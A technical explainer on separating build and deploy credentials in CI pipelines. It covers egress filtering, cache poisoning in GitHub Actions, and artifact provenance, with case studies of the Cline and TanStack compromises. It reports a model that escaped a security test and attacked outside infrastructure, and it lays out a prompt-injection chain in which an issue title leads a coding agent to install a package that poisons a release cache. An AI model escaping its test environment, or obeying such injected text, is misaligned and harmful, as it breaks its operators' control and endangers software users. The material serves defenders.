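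A firewall rule that allows traffic to github.com allows it to every account there, including an attacker's. Malware can carry a token for its author's account and upload stolen files there. The traffic resembles ordinary work on code, so the firewall lets it through. The Trivy attackers had a similar method as a fallback, but it used the victim's token. GitHub has since extended its tool for revoking leaked credentials because recent attackers have posted stolen credentials publicly.

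PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that OpenAI's ready-made list of allowed domains leaves several ways to send data out, and that attacks researchers have demonstrated still work. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in such warnings, but the contents of the list make the claim believable. For example, the list includes azure.com, and Microsoft lets customers give rented servers names that end in azure.com. If the rule covers such names, an attacker could rent a permitted destination.

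OpenAI also lets users restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally only read data. This blocks ordinary uploads and would stop an agent from publishing to npm, even though npm's host is on the list. However, a GET request can still carry a stolen key in its URL to a server whose logs the attacker can read. The restriction also interferes with normal work, because git uses POST requests to fetch code over HTTP.

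Some providers' egress filters allow destinations that the customer didn't choose. Depot, which rents out runners, always permits the addresses of AWS services and GitHub Actions so that its runners keep working, according to its *Use egress filters for GitHub Actions runners*. If those addresses include the AWS management API, a shop hosted on AWS can't use Depot's filter to remove the builder's route to production.

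An allowlist is still worth having, because much malware sends stolen data to a server its author controls, and even an imperfect list blocks that. The list is most effective when it is very short. The shop's build job needs only the repository host, the package mirror and the build registry. Fetching the code in an earlier job and passing it on as a file would remove the repository host from the list.

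### Firewalls outside the runner

Malware with administrator rights on a machine can switch off a firewall running on it. Every job on a GitHub-hosted runner has those rights, and the Trivy attackers knew this. Depot's filter has this weakness because the runner itself applies the rules. A firewall on another machine keeps working even after an attacker takes over the whole runner.

GitHub is building such a firewall for its own runners, which can otherwise connect to anything on the internet. According to GitHub's March 2026 roadmap, the firewall will sit outside the runner's virtual machine, where even an attacker with full control of the runner can't change it. It will filter by web request as well as by address, so an organisation will be able to permit certain domains and types of request. In monitoring mode, it will record each request with the job, step and command that made it. In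 enforcement mode, it will block everything the organisation hasn't permitted.

GitHub aimed to release a public preview between September and December 2026. In its July review of recent changes, GitHub described a technical preview that only logged outbound traffic and left blocking for future work. A log can help identify which addresses a build needs and investigate a theft afterwards, but it can't stop malware from sending out a key.

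A team that needs to block outbound traffic before GitHub offers that feature can run its own runners behind a firewall, or place GitHub-hosted runners in a private Azure network and set outbound rules there. Azure's basic rules filter by IP address rather than domain name, so it is hard to permit a site whose addresses change often. A mirror with one fixed address is much easier to permit.

An attacker can still target the firewall after it is moved off the runner. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI models taking a security test hacked the infrastructure around the test, got out and attacked the company Hugging Face. The firewall and the proxy need updates and restricted access like any other exposed server, and the credentials for managing them should be kept out of the builder context.

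### Network access before the agent starts

A builder needs the internet mostly at the start, to install dependencies. Codex's cloud service uses this to separate access in time. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how a task runs:

1. OpenAI creates a container with the repository's code.
2. A setup script installs packages, with full internet access and any secrets the user has configured.
3. OpenAI removes the secrets and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, turns off internet access.
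4. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, then presents its changes.

An injected instruction in the code can't make the agent send a secret to an outside server if the secret has been removed and the network is off. But a malicious package can run its installation script during setup, when it has access to both the secrets and the network. Separating the phases therefore protects the secrets from the agent much better than from the dependencies. The setup secrets should include only what installation requires, such as a token that can read private packages, and never a production key.

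Removing a secret from the environment doesn't remove copies that the setup script has written to disk. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes putting a GitHub token into git's global configuration during setup so that the script can download private dependencies. Unless the script deletes that entry afterwards, the agent can presumably read it. The agent can presumably also read secrets left in a package manager's settings file, a download log, or `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. OpenAI suggests using `~/.bashrc` for variables that should persist into the agent's phase.

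Ordinary environment variables also remain set for the whole task, so the agent can read a key that a user enters as a variable rather than as a secret.

Credentials left in the container after setup can outlast the task. OpenAI saves the container's state after setup and reuses it for later tasks for up to 12 hours. For business and enterprise customers, everyone with access to the environment shares the saved copy, so one developer's setup script could leave a token in a colleague's session. OpenAI discards the copy when the setup script, variables or secrets change, but a leaked token still works until someone revokes it.

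As its last step, the setup script should delete any files that contain credentials. A token that expires within minutes is safer, because it protects the team even if the script misses a file. Even with the network off, an agent that finds a leftover token can write it into the code it proposes, and anyone can read a pull request in a public repository.

An agent sometimes needs a credential during its own phase, for example to query a bug tracker. OpenAI recommends that developers who build agents on its platform use a credential broker, a service outside the agent's environment that adds the credential to approved requests. The agent can use the credential without seeing it, so it can't copy the credential to a file or send it to anyone. But the broker doesn't limit what an approved request can do. If the shop let its broker add the production key to requests for the cloud's management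 API, the agent could reach production directly without holding the key.

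## Caches, runners and tokens that join the two contexts again

Even when a team gives its builder and deployer different credentials and networks, the builder may still be able to reach the deployment targets indirectly through something they both use.

Shared mutable state is anything that one context can write and another later executes or trusts. The build registry is one example, but the team knows about it and can check what comes out. A download cache usually goes unchecked because people think of it only as a way to save time. The same is true of the disk of a runner that takes both build and deploy jobs.

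Shared state can let one job use another job's credentials. Suppose the online shop's test job and its npm publishing job share a package cache. The test job has only a read-only repository token, but a malicious dependency in it could alter the cached packages. The publishing job would then run the altered packages with access to a credential for releasing the catalogue package.

### How a dependency cache works

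A dependency cache stores downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to download them again. On GitHub, a job typically uses it like this:

1. The job computes a key, for example from the name of the operating system and a hash of the lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package.
2. It asks GitHub for the entry saved under that key. If there is no exact match, GitHub looks for a partial one, according to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*.
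3. It unpacks the entry onto the runner.
4. If GitHub finds nothing, the job downloads the packages and saves them under the key when it finishes.

The hash in the cache key is computed from the lockfile, not the cached packages, so it can't verify what the entry actually contains. A job can therefore poison the cache by saving malicious files under the right key, and later jobs will unpack those files without detecting a problem.

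GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that jobs share caches by branch or tag, not by workflow. Jobs on every branch can read the main branch's cache, but a job on a proposal branch saves to its own branch's cache, so it can't poison the main one. The danger comes from workflows that outsiders can start but that run on the main branch, such as one that answers new issues.

Every job also receives a credential for the cache, even if its workflow never uses caching. In a community discussion, GitHub acknowledged that it issues this credential regardless of the permissions the workflow declares. A job restricted to reading the repository could therefore still write to the cache that the release job uses.

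GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry. But once a repository's cache exceeds its limit, 10 GB by default, GitHub deletes entries that haven't been used recently. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entry, then save a replacement. GitHub used to delete entries once a day, but since November 2025 it has done so immediately, so an attacker can do all of this within one run.

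Two years before the attacks of 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2024) described in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* how to use the cache to move between workflows. In one of the security company Chainguard's repositories, he found a path from a locked-down workflow to a release workflow with access to a signing key. He advised teams never to run untrusted code on the main branch if any other workflow there uses caching. He also warned that a compromised dependency counts as untrusted code, even in a workflow that no outsider can start.

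### Cline's nightly release

Cline makes an open-source coding agent, which had passed five million installations by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that started Claude whenever somebody opened an issue. According to Khan's *Clinejection*, anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, which inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

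On paper, the job was well confined. Its GITHUB_TOKEN could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code, and the only other secret was a key for Anthropic's models. The tokens for publishing Cline belonged to other workflows. One of these built and published a trial version every night, and it restored its dependencies from the main branch's cache. Khan described how an attacker could get from an issue to those tokens:

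1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a certain package.
2. The package's installation script runs on the triage job's runner and replaces the cache entries that the nightly job will look for.
3. The nightly job restores those entries and runs the attacker's code.
4. That code copies the publishing tokens.

Cline's production release workflow didn't use the cache, and the company told Khan that production releases also needed a maintainer's approval. Neither precaution would have stopped the attacker, because anyone with the nightly tokens could bypass that workflow and publish production versions directly. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. An npm token can be limited to a single package,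 but Cline released both versions of its command-line tool as the same package.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up three times over the next five weeks but received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings. Cline removed the triage workflow within half an hour and began to replace its credentials.

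The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that staff had in fact deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

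At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and revoked the right token, so users were exposed for about eight hours.

Cline calls the impact low, which is fair for this release only because of what the intruder chose to install. With the same token, the intruder could have delivered a program that stole credentials from every machine that updated.

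Cline's JetBrains plugin was never at risk from this flaw because it has its own repository and publishing credentials, and a GitHub cache belongs to a single repository. This separation protected the plugin even though apparently nobody set it up with caches in mind.

### Evidence about the intruder

Khan tested only the beginning of this chain, using a copy of Cline's repository and his own API key. Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. He did not poison Cline's real cache or take its tokens. He inferred those steps from the workflow files and from his use of the same technique on other projects.

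Somebody else apparently went further. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly runs failed in a way typical of Cacheract, a public tool Khan wrote to demonstrate cache poisoning. An npm publishing run failed in the same way. In one case, the restored cache entry seemed to lack the expected packages but had altered a clean-up step in the job. Khan considered the triage agent the most obvious way in, though he couldn't confirm it.

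Whoever published the release of 17 February had the npm token, but the release doesn't show how they got it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found. Khan says only that this "presumably" happened, and Cline describes the route an attacker could have taken without saying that this one took it. The failed runs and the anonymous email make theft through the cache likely. It is less certain that an issue title started the attack, because any job that could write to the main branch's cache could have poisoned it.

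Cline's design was not unusual. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) reported that they started from OpenAI's issue labeller and, partly through a cache, gained control over publishing the official Codex package on npm.

### TanStack's release workflow

The attack on TanStack, the family of npm packages whose compromise led to the Grafana Labs intrusion, needed no AI agent. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) gives the times in UTC:

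1. At 10:49 on 11 May 2026, the attacker opened a pull request from a fork. TanStack's ordinary pull-request workflow waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came. Two others used the pull_request_target trigger, which requires no such approval, and started at once.
2. At 11:11 the attacker added malicious code to the request. One of the two workflows measured how a change would affect the size of the package, so it fetched this code and ran it.
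3. At 11:29 the job saved a poisoned set of packages, 1.1 GB in size, under the key that the release workflow would look for.
4. Two minutes later the attacker removed every change from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch. The cache entry remained.
5. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated correction, which started the release workflow. It restored the poisoned packages, and the malicious code ran during the tests.
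6. The code found an identity token in the runner's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. A second merge set off another release run, which did the same.

Between 19:20 and 19:26, the attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. TanStack used trusted publishing, so there was no npm token to steal, but the malicious code ran inside the job that was authorized to publish to npm. The tests had failed, so the workflow's own publishing step never ran. An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes later.

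TanStack thinks it was lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours. It also had no alerts on its own releases.

The person who wrote the size-measuring workflow tried to separate trusted work from untrusted work, as a note in the file explained. One job ran the outsider's code with read-only permissions, and another posted the result as a comment. But the read-only setting didn't apply to the cache, which the workflow shared with releases from the main branch. The mistake is understandable, because nothing in the workflow file shows that a job declared as read-only can write to something the release job will run.

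TanStack says the attacker combined three weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone. These were a workflow that ran a stranger's code, a cache it shared with the publishing workflow, and a token in the release runner's memory. *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), the entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists the same three and adds that the attacker did not modify the publishing workflow. Reviewing changes to that workflow's file would therefore not have revealed the attack.

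SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* reports that every push to the pull request poisoned the cache and that the attacker took a GitHub OAuth token. TanStack's postmortem records a poisoned entry only after the push at 11:11 and does not mention a stolen GitHub OAuth token. TanStack's account is the better guide because its maintainers could see the logs, but they wrote it on the day of the attack and still wanted to verify that the size-measuring job had called GitHub's cache action. Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026), an independent reconstruction, supports TanStack's explanation by tracing the outsider's access to the cache through that job's set-up step.

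The malicious packages collected cloud, GitHub and npm credentials from any machine they were installed on, then tried to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. OpenAI was among those affected, but said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or reached its production systems. It still replaced the certificates that identify its macOS applications as genuine and asked users to update those applications by 12 June.

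### Where each separation failed

| | Cline | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| How an outsider got in | An issue title that an agent read (the likely route) | Code in a pull request |
| Existing split | Triage job had no publishing tokens | Job for outside code had read-only permissions |
| Shared item that defeated it | Main branch's cache, then nightly tokens that could publish production versions | Main branch's cache |
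| Credential used | Long-lived npm token | Identity token from the release job |
| Result | One unauthorised version, available for about 8 hours | 84 malicious versions within about 6 minutes |
| Single change that would have broken the chain | No cache in the nightly job | No cache in the release job |

Some other changes would have helped less. If Cline had used a separate publisher and package name for its nightly versions, as Khan recommends, a thief could still have attacked the people who install nightly versions, but not the much larger number who use the production ones. At TanStack, the size-measuring job would still have run the attacker's code under the ordinary pull_request trigger, but only that pull request could have used the poisoned cache entry.

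TanStack could also have published from a separate job, so that the job running the tests did not have permission to request an identity token. This would have stopped the actual attack, because the tests failed and the publishing job would not have started. If the tests had passed, an attacker could still have hidden malicious code in the packages that the test job passed to the publishing job.

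Overlapping tokens can be harder to find than shared caches, because a token's name describes its purpose and may not reflect everything it permits. The owner of a token called "nightly" can misjudge its permissions, as happened with the domain token at PocketOS. The safest check is for a maintainer to use the nightly token to upload a harmless test version under the production name and see whether the registry rejects it. Cline now tests revoked credentials in a similar way instead of relying on a management page.

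### Safer defaults for fetching code

GitHub released version 7 of its checkout action, the standard step for fetching a repository's code, on 18 June 2026. The new version blocks workflows started by pull_request_target from fetching the code of a pull request from a fork. It also blocks this in workflows started by workflow_run, a trigger that fires after another workflow, if a pull request started the earlier workflow. Teams that need the old behaviour can turn the protection off with a setting that has "unsafe" in its name so that reviewers will notice it.

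On 16 July GitHub was due to add the same protection to older supported versions. Workflows that refer to the action by a moving tag such as "v4" get the change automatically, but workflows pinned to an exact release or commit hash don't. TanStack's vulnerable workflow was pinned to release 6.0.2, so this fix wouldn't have reached it until somebody updated the file. Pinning holds back useful updates as well as malicious ones, so teams that pin need a routine for updating.

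The protection covers only the checkout action. A script can still fetch the same code with git, a workflow triggered by a comment can still check out a stranger's changes, and the action will still fetch an unrelated repository that an attacker controls. The protection wouldn't have helped Cline, because the agent installed the attacker's package through its shell.

### Which triggers can still write to the main cache

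A more important change followed on 26 June. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, a job now gets read-only access to the cache if a non-collaborator can trigger the event and the workflow runs from the default branch and uses that branch's cache. If such a job tries to save an entry, it logs a warning and continues.

This rule would probably have prevented both cache poisonings. TanStack's workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which GitHub names as untrusted. Anyone could start Cline's workflow by opening an issue, and it used the main branch's cache.

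GitHub lists seven triggers that keep full access to the default branch's cache. Each can still give outside material a way in:

| Trigger | What sets it off | Possible way in |
|---|---|---|
| `push` | A new commit | A malicious dependency that the tests load |
| `schedule` | The clock | Issues that a nightly agent reads |
| `workflow_dispatch` | A manual start | Text that a maintainer passes to an agent |
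| `repository_dispatch` | A request from another system | Text that the other system forwards |
| `delete` | The deletion of a branch or tag | A malicious dependency of the clean-up job |
| `registry_package` | A package published or updated on GitHub | The contents of that package |
| `page_build` | A build of a GitHub Pages website | A malicious dependency of the job |

Triggers that use a different branch's cache, such as pull_request and release, also keep write access, but only to that other cache.

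The rule depends on who can trigger the event, not on what the job then reads. Suppose the shop's agent sorts new issues as they arrive. Under the new rule, it can't write to the main cache. If the shop instead runs the same agent once a night, the schedule triggers the job and the agent gets write access again, although it reads the same issues from the same strangers. Wang and colleagues found that most injection flaws in AI workflows start with an issue, so this gap matters for teams with scheduled agents.

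Compromised dependencies are probably the bigger remaining problem, because almost every project tests its main branch after a merge. A push triggers that test job, so the job can write to the cache, and it loads packages written by hundreds of strangers. A malicious package can poison the cache entry that the next release will restore, as Khan warned in 2024.

A team would also struggle to notice a poisoned cache entry. According to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, GitHub's audit log records when somebody deletes a cache entry through the API, but has no documented event for creating one. The list of entries shows when each appeared and for which branch, but not which run saved it, so a poisoned entry in the main cache looks just like a genuine one. The same analysis notes that GitHub's announcement mentions no release of Enterprise Server,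 the version that companies run on their own machines, so those companies should check whether theirs has the new rule.

GitHub's rule applies only to its own cache. Many teams use a faster one from another company, which may restrict access differently. Until 26 September 2025, Depot's cache let every repository in an organisation read what the others had saved, according to Depot's *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025). With such a cache, even moving the release workflow to its own repository would not have separated it from the other repositories.

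### Cache permissions for each job

Teams can close most of these gaps themselves with the cache-mode setting. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) reported it as available in September. A workflow or a single job can set it to "write", "read" or "none". In GitHub's proposal for the setting, the cache service enforces the choice, so code running in the job can't get around it. GitHub recommends "none" for workflows that run AI agents, which rarely need a cache.

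A release job needs its cache access set to "none", because "read" still lets it restore a cache that another job has poisoned. "Read" only stops the release job from poisoning other jobs. In the TanStack attack, the release workflow only had to read the cache for the attack to work.

GitHub's example in the proposal let a trusted release job write to the cache. An early commenter objected that a nightly build with write access could still poison such a release, and recommended that publishing jobs restore nothing from the cache. The Cline and TanStack incidents clearly show the objection was right.

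The setting is in the workflow file, and the proposal keeps "write" as the default, so a new workflow gets full access unless its author restricts it. GitHub left an organisation-wide policy for later. Until that exists, a team has to check for the setting when reviewing each new workflow, and an agent that can edit workflow files without review can remove the setting.

### Runners that take more than one job

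The shop might run its own build machine to save money. If the same machine runs the test job and then the deploy job, anything the test job leaves behind can affect the deployment. A malicious dependency could change a tool that the deploy job uses, or leave a program running that waits for the production credential to appear in memory. The dependency doesn't need a cache or a secret to do this. Separate credentials don't prevent the attack, because the deploy job uses its credential on a machine that the attacker already controls.

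Destroying each runner after a single job removes most of this risk. GitHub's own runners already work this way. The consultancy ConSol recommends single-job runners, together with runner groups, which restrict the repositories that may use a machine. For self-hosted runners, trackr.live adds that the team must also reset the underlying machine and any attached storage. This is easy to get wrong because teams often attach a permanent disk to keep builds fast, so each job starts on a clean machine but uses a disk that the last job could write to.

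A team that can't provide a new runner for every job should at least keep a separate machine for deployments. A test job that leaves something behind can then damage later tests but not reach production. A new machine doesn't protect against a poisoned cache, because the job downloads the cache onto it.

### Shared container layers

Container images can have the same problem. A build tool assembles an image in layers, one for each instruction in a recipe file, and can save the layers for reuse. To decide whether to reuse a layer, the tool typically checks whether the instruction and its input files match those of the earlier build. It doesn't rerun the instruction to check that the result is the same.

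Suppose the shop's test job and release build can both write to a shared store of layers. A malicious package in the test job could save a harmful layer as the cached result of the instruction "install the dependencies". The recipe and the lockfile haven't changed, so the release build reuses that layer in the production image. Unlike a poisoned package cache, a poisoned layer can reach the shop's servers without the attacker's code first running during the release job. The image's digest won't reveal the tampering, because the build tool computes it after adding the layer.

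Base images, which teams use to build their own images, need similar care. The shop should refer to its base image by digest, as it does for the images it deploys, and let only a dedicated job publish new base images.

### Build time against clean release builds

A clean release build starts on a new machine, restores nothing that another job saved and downloads every dependency again. This takes longer, but the added time can be small if only releases skip the cache. For example, if a cache saves three minutes per run and a team runs 60 tests and two releases a day, turning it off for releases would add six minutes of machine time a day, compared with 186 minutes if it were turned off for every run.

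Cline removed caches from the workflows that handle publishing credentials. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack went further, disabling all of its pnpm and GitHub Actions caches and replacing pull_request_target with workflow_run. Cline's choice seems better for most teams, because developers wait for tests many times a day, caches shorten that wait, and a poisoned test job without useful credentials does limited harm. TanStack's choice is understandable a few days after an attack, when nobody can be sure which cache entries are safe.

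Clean release builds are harder to justify for a large program that takes hours to compile from scratch, because they could delay an urgent security fix by an afternoon. A team with such a program could build its releases in a separate repository, where no tests or agents run. GitHub would give that repository its own cache, and only release builds could write to it.

Another option is to keep the cache and verify its contents. Many lockfiles record a hash for each package, so a package manager can reject a downloaded archive that doesn't match. This works for the original archives but not for folders of installed packages, which is what Cline's nightly workflow cached. The strange entry in Cline's cache seems to have altered a clean-up step unrelated to packages, so unpacking an entry may be enough to cause harm. A team that relies on verification therefore has to check the whole entry before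 unpacking it, and GitHub offers no built-in way to do this.

The shop should build its releases clean, since this adds only six minutes a day. Clean builds prevent one job from poisoning another, but they don't make the dependencies safe. If the lockfile lists a malicious version of a package, a clean build will download it again.

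## What the deployer checks before it accepts an artifact

Even a clean build can produce a harmful artifact, so the online shop's deployer has to check what it receives. The best place for this check is the build registry, the only channel through which the builder is supposed to send software to the deployer. The build job can write to the registry but not to production, and the deployer takes images only from the registry. A check there covers every release, whichever job, package or agent contributed to it.

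The deployer checks each artifact even though the shop already limits who can write to the registry. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to users, advises against relying on permissions alone. A team could in theory allow only the official build job to upload images, but SLSA warns that such configurations are "almost impossible to get right and keep right". Grafana Labs and Cline, for example, each left a stolen token working while they were replacing their credentials.

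The check should run in the deployer context, and the team should keep its rules there too, where the builder can't edit them.

### Approving a tag and approving a digest

Suppose the shop's maintainers approve each image by its tag:

1. At 10:00 the build job uploads an image whose digest begins with 3f9a and points the tag "shop:v42" at it.
2. At 10:30 a maintainer tests the image and approves "shop:v42".
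3. At 10:40 a malicious package in another build job uploads a different image, with a digest beginning b71c, and moves the tag to it.
4. At 11:00 the deployer asks the registry for "shop:v42" and installs b71c.

The maintainer approved "shop:v42", but by the time the deployer installed "shop:v42", the name referred to a different artifact. Nobody had forged the approval or broken into the deployer.

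If the maintainer instead approves `shop@sha256:3f9a…`, the deployer requests that digest at 11:00 and gets either the approved image or an error. The attacker can still move the tag, but the deployer no longer uses it. A registry rule against overwriting tags would also have stopped this attack, but pinning the digest works even if somebody forgets to set that rule.

Attackers do move tags on images. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) describes an attack on KICS, the security company Checkmarx's scanner for configuration files. On 22 April 2026, somebody with stolen publishing credentials moved five existing tags on Docker Hub, including "latest" and "v2.1.20", to malicious images, and created two new tags. The altered scanner still worked, but it also sent its results, which often contain secrets, to the attacker. According to McCarthy's *Checkmarx Supply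 Chain Attack* (2026), an automatic update at the password manager company Bitwarden pulled the malicious image, which led to attackers taking over a release of Bitwarden's command-line tool that people downloaded 334 times in 93 minutes.

Docker advises users to refer to the scanner by digest. This protects a build until the digest changes, so a bot that updates digests can still bring in a malicious image.

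Kubernetes accepts an image reference that contains both a tag and a digest, such as `shop:v42@sha256:3f9a…`. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, only the digest is then used to fetch the image. The tag is a label for human readers, and nothing ensures that it is accurate. An agent could propose a manifest with "v42" next to the digest of another image, so a reviewer has to compare the digest itself.

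Some tools replace tags with digests automatically. Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* describes one that adds digests to everything deployed in a cluster, which prevents the mix of old and new copies that can result when a tag moves between two downloads. But this tool looks up the tag at deployment, after the approval, so in the shop's case it would have pinned the deployment to b71c. The same document also describes Skaffold, which can write the digest into the manifest when it builds the image, so the maintainer has a digest to approve.

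A matching digest proves that the deployer is installing the bytes the maintainer approved, but it doesn't show who built them or from what source. If the malicious package had tampered with the first image before 10:00, the maintainer would have approved the digest of a malicious image.

### Signatures and the separate signer

A digital signature proves that somebody with a particular private key signed the artifact. The deployer verifies it with the matching public key, which doesn't need to be secret. If the deployer accepts only signed images, an attacker with write access to the registry can't release anything new without also being able to sign it. According to SLSA, access to the key then determines what users accept, regardless of the registry's permissions.

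The attacker could still move the tag to an image that the shop signed a year ago and that has a known security hole. The signature on that image is valid, so the deployer also needs the approved digest.

Signatures are much less useful if the build job holds the key. A malicious dependency in that job could sign an image of its own, or copy the key and sign images from another machine for months. SLSA's strictest build level requires the build platform to store the signing key in a secure system that only the platform's own service account can use. The environment that runs the team's build steps must have no access to the key.

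VirtusLab's *Build Identities and Secrets* recommends separate identities for building, signing and publishing. The signer receives a digest and evidence about the build. It can sign but can't rebuild or publish. The publisher can release the signed artifact but can't sign another one. No credential passes from one identity to the next. If someone steals the publisher's credential, the team can revoke it without replacing the signing key.

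A separate signer doesn't help much if it signs every digest it receives. An attacker who controls the build job can send it the digest of a malicious image, just as an attacker in OpenSSH's unprivileged process could ask for signatures without seeing the key. This is still better than a stolen key, because the attacker can no longer request signatures once the team cleans up the build job. But to reject a bad image, the signer needs information that the build job can't falsify.

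VirtusLab also recommends testing that each identity can do its own work but not another identity's. For example, the shop can try to sign a harmless image with the build job's credentials and confirm that the signer rejects the request.

### Provenance and what to compare it with

Provenance shows where an image came from, which a signature alone does not. On GitHub, it takes the form of an artifact attestation, a signed statement that, according to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, records the repository, workflow, commit, environment and triggering event.

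How far the deployer can trust such a statement depends on who produced it. The current version of SLSA, 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, has three levels for builds. SLSA's *Build* sets them out as follows:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
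| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Tampering during the build |

GitHub attestations reach SLSA Level 2 by default. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a conference presentation, observes that most teams who say "SLSA" mean Level 2, so a supplier that claims to follow SLSA may not isolate its builds.

Provenance has no effect until somebody checks it, as GitHub's documentation also warns. Adapted to the shop, SLSA's procedure goes like this:

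1. The deployer verifies the signature and confirms that it belongs to a build platform the shop trusts.
2. It compares the digest in the provenance with the digest of the image.
3. It checks that the source repository is "storefront" and that the build used the expected workflow and settings.
4. It rejects the image if the provenance contains a setting that it doesn't recognise.

The shop should also require that the image was built from the main branch. These SLSA comparisons are designed for an attacker who can start builds and upload to the registry but can't write to the source repository. The shop's agent can write to proposal branches. An image built from one of those branches comes from the right repository and perhaps the right workflow file, but nobody has reviewed its code.

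Some facts in a record may come from the build job rather than the platform. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* advises teams to document which facts the platform measures and which the build only reports. Even at Level 3, SLSA lets the build job supply the digest of its own output. The risk is limited because a job that could report the digest of a malicious image could also have produced that image.

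Provenance worked well against the attack on KICS. The malicious images came from a repository that the attacker had created one day earlier. Docker noticed this and the lack of a matching release in Checkmarx's own repository, and began its review within about half an hour of the upload. A deployer that required provenance from Checkmarx's repository would have rejected the images immediately, because the attacker had the credentials to upload an image but apparently no way to run Checkmarx's build.

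### Why the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance

The TanStack attacker's code entered the genuine release job through a poisoned cache and used the job's own identity token to obtain a signature for the malicious packages' provenance. That provenance accurately named the project's repository, its release workflow and the main branch, so a deployer that compared these details with the expected values would have accepted the packages.

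SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes several news reports that the packages had valid Level 3 provenance, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. At Level 3, a build must not be able to poison another build's cache, affect the environment of a later build, or reach the platform's signing secrets. The TanStack attack violated all three rules, and SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have prevented it. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the conclusion follows from the cache rule alone.

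Level 3 would not have helped if the malicious code had been in a dependency that TanStack's lockfile requested. Under the specification, Level 3 ensures only that a well-intentioned build runs securely, and an artifact's level does not indicate the level of its dependencies.

Teams on GitHub can reach SLSA Level 3 by building in a reusable workflow that many repositories share. SLSA notes that this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the workflow. The workflow should run with caching turned off, because if it restored the calling repository's dependency cache, it would presumably load any poisoned packages in that cache too.

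SLSA points out that both of the runs that published malicious TanStack packages had failed, which consumers' tools don't normally check. With one more query to GitHub, the shop's deployer can refuse any image whose build run hasn't finished successfully, though this would catch only clumsy attacks.

Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate set of levels for source code, which let a team record whether a commit went through the required review and whether branch rules were active at the time. These records fill a gap in build provenance, which can be accurate even when the code was never reviewed. They would not have exposed the TanStack attack, because the commit that started the release was a legitimate fix.

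### Policy at admission

If only the deployment workflow checks provenance, an attacker who steals the deployer's credential can avoid the check by sending commands straight to the target. An admission policy puts the check at the target. A Kubernetes cluster can run an admission controller, which examines each request to run something and can refuse it. The controller applies the same rules whether the request comes from the deployer, an administrator or an attacker with a stolen credential.

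GitHub's *Enforce artifact attestations* explains how to set this up with a controller from Sigstore, the open-source project whose signing system GitHub uses. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) announced a preview of support for a second controller, OPA Gatekeeper, which can require provenance, a list of the software's components or a custom attestation. A team could use a custom attestation to record that a maintainer approved a particular digest.

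An admission policy proves nothing new about an image. It shows that every image the controller admitted met the rules, so its value depends on how strict they are. GitHub's ready-made policy has several gaps that a team should close:

- It accepts images from anywhere in the team's GitHub organisation, which includes images built from an agent's branch or in an experimental repository.
- It has no effect until an administrator labels the namespaces (divisions of the cluster) where it should apply. Anyone who can remove the label can presumably turn the policy off.
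- A team can exempt images by name, and GitHub's example admits every version of a common utility image without an attestation.

The deployer's role should therefore not have permission to change namespace labels or the controller's settings. The shop doesn't use Kubernetes, so its deployer has to check images in its own workflow. This is weaker, because it protects only releases that go through the workflow, but it is still much better than no check.

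### Independent rebuilding

The organization can test whether an image matches its source by building it twice. A second builder takes the same commit and builds it on separate machines, without the first builder's caches or credentials. If the two results have the same digest, an attacker would have had to tamper with both builds in the same way to alter the image.

Rebuilding the artifact and comparing digests is the only check here that could have exposed the TanStack attack from the packages themselves. A clean rebuild wouldn't have contained the attacker's code, so the digests would have differed. But rebuilding can't reveal a malicious package listed in the lockfile, because both builds will download it and the digests will match.

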